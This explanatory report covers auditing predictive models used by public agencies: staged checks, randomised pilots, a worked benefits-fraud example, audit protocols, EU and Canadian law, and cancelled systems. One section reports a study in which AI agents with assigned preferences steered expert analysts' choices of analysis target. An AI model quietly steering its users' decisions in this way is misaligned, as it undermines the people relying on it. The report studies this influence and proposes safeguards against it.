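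Both analyses assume that the agency is providing a benefit. Visiting twice as many families to offer help does little harm if half of them turn out not to need it. But investigating twice as many families for child abuse, or detaining twice as many defendants, would harm people who should have been left alone. Better prediction can matter much more for such decisions because it also reduces the number of people wrongly investigated or detained. Perdomo explicitly excludes these cases.

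### Compared with what the agency does now

A model with all these faults may still be better than what it replaces. Without a model, an agency distributes help through waiting lists, eligibility categories and the judgement of tired officials, rather than according to who benefits most. Johnson and Zhang (2022) call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* summarises their study of housing vouchers, where the priority categories combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and no one had designed them to achieve a particular housing outcome. An auditor who rejects a model because it ranks people by risk may leave rules like these in place.

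There is some evidence that prediction tools can improve on current practice. Bail research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that judges detain some low-risk defendants and release some high-risk ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state replaced judges' discretion with algorithmic risk assessments. But it warns that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that come with them. Mortality was lower after one hospital system launched sepsis warnings, though this is also a before-and-after comparison.

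This argument identifies the right comparison, but that comparison does not automatically favour the model. In the example with 100 places, a lottery prevented 8.5 crises and an accurate risk model prevented 2. If the programme had instead prevented a quarter of crises in both groups, the model would have prevented 15 and the lottery 11.25. The result therefore depends on how effective the help is in each group, which cannot be inferred from the model's accuracy or the faults of current practice.

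Wang and colleagues would put the burden of justification on the developer. That seems fair where a wrong decision means jail or an investigation. For an offer of help, it is more reasonable to hold the model and the current process to the same test. The auditor lists which of last year's applicants the current rule chose and which the model would have chosen for the same number of places, then looks at the people on only one list. If the two lists are nearly the same, the model can do little good or harm beyond its cost. If they differ, the auditor judges which of those people the programme is likely to help, using any evidence about similar people. The current process may also have advantages that the lists don't show, such as an official who listens to an appeal.

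### When only a randomised pilot will do

Sometimes none of this is enough, because past decisions make it impossible to tell from the records whom the programme helps, or because staff respond to scores in ways nobody could predict from a meeting. If the plausible results range from clear benefit to clear harm, the agency needs a randomised trial.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some doctors get access to the model and researchers compare the average outcomes of all patients in each group. Randomising doctors or offices rather than individual patients keeps the groups separate, since a doctor who has learned from the model's scores may treat every patient differently. The trial also avoids the problem in New Jersey, because a change in the law would affect both groups.

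What the agency should randomise depends on what it doesn't know. If it doubts that visits work, it can draw lots among flagged families when there aren't enough places for all of them. If it knows that visits work but doubts the model, it can randomly assign some offices to choose families by score and others to choose as they do now, with the same number of visits. To separate the model's effect from that of extra staff, it needs three groups of offices: one carries on as before, one gets extra caseworkers, and one gets the same number of extra caseworkers plus the scores. The university trial had no equivalent of the second group, so it can't show what the alerts contributed.

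A trial may need more families than are available. It would need about 120 families with the programme and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in crises from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,500 with and 9,500 without. Randomising offices instead of families increases both figures, because families at the same office tend to have similar outcomes. A small city could therefore confirm that the programme works well for the second group of families but could never measure its slight effect on the first. It may not need to, since a trial large enough to rule out a fall of more than 10 points would show that the places should go to other families.

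A trial is unnecessary when it is already clear that flagging people cannot change their outcomes, for example because the service has no free places and no money for more. It may also be unnecessary when earlier trials have shown the help works about equally well for everyone eligible and does no harm, as with some vaccines. The agency then only has to find eligible people who have not had it.

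## How auditors combine the checks and stop a project

A randomised pilot should usually come last, because it takes the longest and is the only check in which the system's mistakes can hurt anyone. An auditor who starts with documents and old records may find a fault that makes the pilot unnecessary.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

Suppose an auditor can read the documents in 3 days, with a one-in-five chance of finding a fatal fault; examine the historical data in 15 days, with a one-in-three chance; and run a pilot in 200 days, with a one-in-two chance. If the faults are independent and the auditor stops at the first fatal one, doing the checks in this order takes an average of 122 days per project. The reverse order takes an average of 209. The average is lowest when the auditor does the checks in increasing order of days divided by the chance of finding a fatal fault, which here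 gives 15, 45 and 400.

Nobody knows exactly how likely each check is to end the project, but the checks differ so much in cost that their order rarely changes. An expensive check should come earlier only when it is very likely to end the project. For example, if experienced staff doubt that home visits help anyone, the agency should test the visits before it pays for a model.

| Stage | Evidence to request | Finding that should stop or change the project | Who can decide |
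|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and arithmetic | Goal, name of the target column, planned action, required performance, staff numbers, legal basis | Nobody can name the target; the base rate makes the requirement implausible; no help is available after a flag | The official who pays for the project |
| Historical data | Definitions of each column, table of past decisions and outcomes, sample of case files | The target departs from the construct; outcomes are missing for people the model will judge | The same official, with the head of the service |
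| Trained model | Prototype, code that selects the training records, results of simpler models | A rule with a few variables does as well; the model mainly predicts something it should not | The data team for the model, the head of the service for a new target |
| Live cases without effect | Hidden scores, the time of each score, later outcomes | Flags come too late or repeat what staff already know | The manager whose staff would use the scores |
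| Pilot | Random assignment, outcomes, complaints and appeals | Results are no better than current practice, or people come to harm | Someone outside the project, such as a council committee |

The auditor rarely appears in the last column, because an auditor can recommend ending a project, but someone who controls the money or the service has to end it. The data team can reject a poor model on its own, but it should not change the target alone, because that changes policy. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that agencies often discuss the limits of their data only after a team has invested in an idea and become reluctant to consider others.

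Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, distinguish evidence that developers disclose, such as documentation, from evidence that an auditor collects through direct access to the database or the model. In their scheme, direct access lets the auditor check the documentation about the data, the model and its deployment, but not about how the team formulated the problem. An auditor of the specification therefore depends heavily on documents and on interviews with the people who wrote them.

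They also explain why an ordinary compliance test, which compares a system with its specification, cannot reveal blind spots in the design, such as a wrong target. One remedy they discuss is having developers write out an argument for why the system is good enough to use, with its assumptions and evidence, so that the auditor can attack each assumption. They also want a justified decision to proceed or stop at every critical phase, which lets the auditor's objections affect whether the project continues.

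### A benefits-fraud model, stage by stage

Suppose a regional agency pays housing benefit to 50,000 households and wants to train a model on five years of past investigations to find fraud. The model must find half of all fraud, and at least 80% of the claims it flags must be fraudulent. The agency will suspend payment on each flagged claim until an investigator has examined it.

The auditor first asks which column records fraud. The answer is "overpayment established", which staff tick whenever a household has received too much money, including when the household or the agency made an honest mistake. The auditor then looks for a base rate. The agency checks a random sample of claims each year for its accounts, and based on these checks, an estimated 2% of claims, or 1,000, are fraudulent.

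To find 500 dishonest claims with a PPV of 80%, the model could wrongly flag at most 125 of the 49,000 honest claims, a false positive rate of 0.26%. At a more typical rate of 5%, the agency would suspend payments to 2,450 honest households to find 500 dishonest ones. Its investigators complete 100 cases a month, so some households would wait nearly two and a half years for a decision. After a few days' work, the auditor can tell the official in charge that the plan to suspend payments must be dropped unless the supplier can explain how the model will reach 0.26%.

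The historical data contain 6,000 investigations, of which 2,400 found an overpayment. Investigators chose most of these cases from tip-offs and from a rule that singles out self-employed people, so the records contain little information about anyone else. The auditor draws 200 of the 2,400 files and has two experienced investigators reread them. They conclude that 50 were fraud and 150 were mistakes, mostly late reports of a change in income. Even a perfect model of overpayments would therefore have a PPV for fraud of about 25% (19% to 31%, allowing for sampling error), so no algorithm trained to predict overpayments can reach 80%.

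The agency could end the project here, but it also has a more modest use for the same prediction. It rewrites the specification so that the model predicts overpayments from any cause and a clerk phones each flagged household to correct its details. Clerks must find an error in at least 30% of these calls. To get labels for all kinds of households, clerks check 3,000 claims drawn at random and find 240 overpayments.

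The clerks have time to call 2.4% of households a year, or the 72 highest-scoring of the 3,000 claims. The team scores each claim with a prototype trained on the other claims. Of the top 72, 33 were overpaid (46%), compared with 21 of the 72 (29%) picked by a simple rule based on late income reports. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval, about 35%, is above the required 30%. The auditor also tests whether the score predicts which households speak another language at home as accurately as it predicts overpayments, since a model could learn to flag people who struggle with the forms.

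In a silent trial, the prototype flags 300 claims over three months. Clerks check them all and find that 138 had been overpaid, again 46%. But staff had already dealt with 90 of the flagged claims before the prototype flagged them, and those 90 included 84 of the errors. Of the other 210 flags, only 54 (26%) would have led to a new correction. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the calls would probably miss the 30% requirement. The manager has the team exclude claims that a clerk has already opened and repeat the trial. This time, 105 of 300 flags (35%) would have led to a new correction.

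For the pilot, the agency randomly selects 600 of 1,200 flagged households to call. It decides beforehand to count both corrected errors and households that give up a benefit they were entitled to. After six months, 42 of the 600 households that were called have given up such a benefit, compared with 18 of the 600 that were not. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The calls have frightened some people into giving up benefits, so the committee should stop them even though the predictions were good. It might allow another pilot with a friendlier letter.

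### What published protocols ask about the target

Instead of inventing such questions, an auditor can start from one of several published protocols, though these differ in how directly they examine the target. Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol based on validity. The agency first describes the decision and says what it would ask an oracle who knew the future. It then lists the outcomes in its data, when each becomes known, whether the decision affects it, and for whom it is most likely to differ from the oracle's answer. The benefits agency would ask the oracle whether the claimant knowingly gave false information. Comparing that question with the recorded outcome, "overpayment established", would immediately reveal the problem.

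Wang and colleagues provide a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each of seven flaws they find in predictive optimization. These flaws include a mismatch between target and construct, and good predictions that do not lead to good decisions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) introduced SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), a general framework for internal audits. The Situate AI Guidebook has 132 questions about goals and intended use, society and law, data and modelling, and the organisation itself.

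*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses seven three-by-three grids instead of a questionnaire. The main grid plots the performance a team can realistically expect against the minimum the model needs to be useful. Others cover differences between groups, the cost of errors, data quality, and facts the model cannot observe. A proposal falls in a red zone if it needs excellent performance but the team can expect only moderate performance.

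| Protocol | How it treats the target | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coston and colleagues | Compares the recorded outcome with the answer an oracle would give | A sketch, not yet tried with practitioners |
| Wang and colleagues | Includes target mismatch as one of seven flaws | Its developers applied the seven flaws to eight systems, using published evidence |
| SMACTR | Does not focus on validity | Illustrated with a hypothetical photo booth that detects smiles |
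| Kawakami and colleagues | Covers goals, data and modelling limits | Written with 32 people from agencies and advocacy groups, with pilots planned |
| Saxena and colleagues | Has no separate grid for the target, though two grids cover data quality and missing facts | Applied in hindsight to six systems |

The Situate AI Guidebook involved the most contact with practitioners. Over eight months, Kawakami and colleagues worked with agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups. Some of the agencies had already halted tools that failed. Participants said the guidebook's questions were critical to deciding whether to go ahead, but that agencies don't discuss them proactively. This is good evidence that practitioners find the questions relevant, but the planned pilots would still have to test whether answering them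 changes decisions.

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization in 387 reports, articles and web pages. They selected eight with especially serious consequences, including COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and judged each against the seven flaws. They found concrete or partial evidence of the flaw in all 56 combinations of system and flaw. But they chose prominent systems and drew the flaws from past controversies, so the result may overstate how often the flaws occur in less prominent systems.

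Saxena and colleagues based their grids on 774 cases, 261 of which involved harm, and refined them with comments from about 20 academic researchers, five data scientists and three designers. Their best example compares two tools from Allegheny County. The Family Screening Tool informs decisions to investigate parents, so it needs excellent performance, which they consider unattainable with the county's records. Hello Baby uses similar records to offer voluntary support to parents of newborns. Moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby because families who don't need the support can decline it and every family can get basic services.

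The comparison shows how changing the action can make a prediction usable, as it did for a time at the benefits agency. But both tools predict placement in foster care. If placement reflects how officials see poor families, Hello Baby may send its offers to the families the county tends to separate rather than those who need help most. A team could rate the project as low-risk on the grids without anyone raising this problem, so an auditor should answer Coston and colleagues' oracle question before using the grids. Also, when Saxena and colleagues placed the existing systems on the grids, they already knew how those systems had turned out. A fairer test would have teams rate new proposals and wait for the results.

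### When an AI assistant helps choose the target

A protocol works only if the people answering it think about their answers, and analysts increasingly work with AI assistants. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* describes a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic in which each expert analyst worked with an AI agent that had a randomly assigned preference about how to design the analysis. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting, and in 92% of choices about outcome measures alone.

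If each choice had two options and the agent was equally likely to prefer either, analysts who ignored the agent would still match its preference half the time by chance. An agreement rate of 86% would then mean that the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. This influence is not always harmful, since two options may be equally defensible. But language models often choose the wrong target when nobody specifies it, and these results suggest that an expert working alongside one is a weak safeguard against this error.

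An analyst who has adopted the assistant's suggestion may sincerely defend it, so an auditor can't rely on the analyst's own account. A statement of the construct and target that the analyst wrote before opening the assistant is better evidence. The auditor can also have another analyst choose a target from the same brief without an assistant. If the two targets differ, the team has to explain its choice to the head of the service.

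The auditor should also ask how many analyses the team ran. The same paper cites work by Bertran and colleagues in which autonomous AI analysts received the same data and hypothesis but reached different conclusions. Changing the underlying model or the persona in its prompt changed their conclusions, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods. A reviewer who sees only the chosen analysis could approve it without learning that ten others reached the opposite conclusion.

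### Who has to prove the case

Auditors often finish without a clear answer, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, because the public accepted such systems because of those promises. Since they believe that the seven flaws recur and that technical fixes cannot remove them, they would presume that a new system has them too. Developers would have to answer each objection before they could proceed.

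The presumption against predictive optimization allows exceptions. Wang and colleagues accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday and send them advertisements. They set a higher standard when the decision-maker is a government, when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden such as detention, or when people cannot avoid it by going elsewhere. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would do serious harm. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they write that the concerns they raise cause it to "fail on its own terms".

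The opposing view is that a prediction model is one policy among others. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about the paper of nearly the same name, describes introducing such a system as a policy change that agencies should evaluate against the decision process they would otherwise use. Johnson and Zhang consider bureaucratic categories crude, untested and open to pressure from organised groups, which supports this view.

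Wang and colleagues reply that categories need not be crude or untested. In a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that people can work out by hand has been about as accurate as machine learning, and an agency can evaluate a rule just as it can evaluate a model. They give the example of early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the United States. States made limited use of predictions by giving older people priority, but they also gave priority to health workers, partly in recognition of the risks those workers had taken. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come.

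Both positions require evidence about how the system would perform, but they differ over what an agency should do when there is none. The agency and its supplier should always have to produce the evidence, since they hold the records and an outside critic usually doesn't. The standard that evidence has to meet can vary with the stakes. A lack of evidence should end the benefits agency's proposal if it wants to suspend payments, but is a reason to run a small trial with a comparison group if it wants to phone people and correct their details.

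### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes some of this duty on developers. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. Developers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10, which comes closest to covering the problem specification, requires them to document their design choices and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also assess whether the available data are suitable and examine them for bias.

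The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

A wrong target could still pass. The developer of a health-cost algorithm could state that cost represents need and show that the model predicts cost accurately for every group. Article 10 does not explicitly require a comparison with a second measure of need. For most listed uses, the developer does its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to challenge the assumption before the system goes on sale. But an auditor, regulator or court can later test the written statement.

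Since February 2025, the Act has banned a few specifications outright. These include emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and predictions that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime is exempt. The ban on crime predictions might affect the first version of the benefits-fraud specification, because benefit fraud is a crime in many countries and the model would select people by their characteristics. A lawyer should examine this in the first stage. A model that looks for overpayments from any cause is legally safer, provided the agency does not treat the score as a sign of guilt.

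Because of the word "solely", a developer could combine a personal profile with one recorded fact, such as a past police report, and argue that the ban no longer applies, even though the target is still doubtful. The emotion ban also doesn't cover most other settings, such as shops, where the same software would still lack a trustworthy measure of emotion.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put a system into use. A questionnaire assigns each system an impact level from I to IV, and every level above I requires review by at least one qualified expert. The level mostly reflects how serious and how reversible the decision's effects are, so an agency can classify a system correctly even if the system has the wrong target. The reviewer may not examine the target, so an agency could reasonably include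 Coston and colleagues' questions in the reviewer's instructions.

### What has stopped real projects

A project is easiest to stop while it is still a proposal. For example, the proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after transplant never came into force, partly because it gave patients a poor incentive, according to Wang and colleagues.

According to Kawakami and colleagues, Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before it realised that over 90% of the flags were false. By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people. Someone reviewing 20 randomly chosen flags in the first week would have found about 18 false ones.

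Evidence about one system can also lead an agency to withdraw another. Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate after researchers and journalists criticised a similar tool in Allegheny County for racial bias. Epic stopped selling its first sepsis model after an independent test and a series of news reports, but many organisations kept using it. Whoever decides to stop a system should therefore name who will switch off the copies already running.

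*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public agencies in several countries had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was the agencies' own doubts about whether the system worked, but press investigations, legal action and criticism from civil society also played a part. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. It describes a repeating process of six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

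In that sequence, after somebody finds the fault, somebody also has to explain it, make it known and persuade the people in charge. An internal auditor may have trouble with the middle phases, because the employer can keep the report private. An agency can help by agreeing, before it knows the audit results, to publish them. Neither study can show how often such efforts succeed, because both selected systems that organisations had stopped or paused. Projects that a team quietly dropped at the planning stage also leave few public records, so early technical objections may be more effective than these collections suggest.

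Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look for possible fraud, but stopped the project after a pilot. An earlier Dutch algorithm for detecting benefit fraud had led to false accusations against about 30,000 parents and helped to bring down the government. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's project in 2025. Smart Check's developers chose a method whose workings people could inspect and left out nationality and gender. When tests showed that the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the difference.

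The city then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city ended the project.

The correction for bias had worked on old records but not on new applicants. The old records came from past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. An auditor could have raised this before training by asking for the outcomes of a random sample of applications, as the invented benefits agency did. Even so, a limited pilot was enough to show the city that its model did not improve on current practice, and the city accepted the result although it had already paid for the work.
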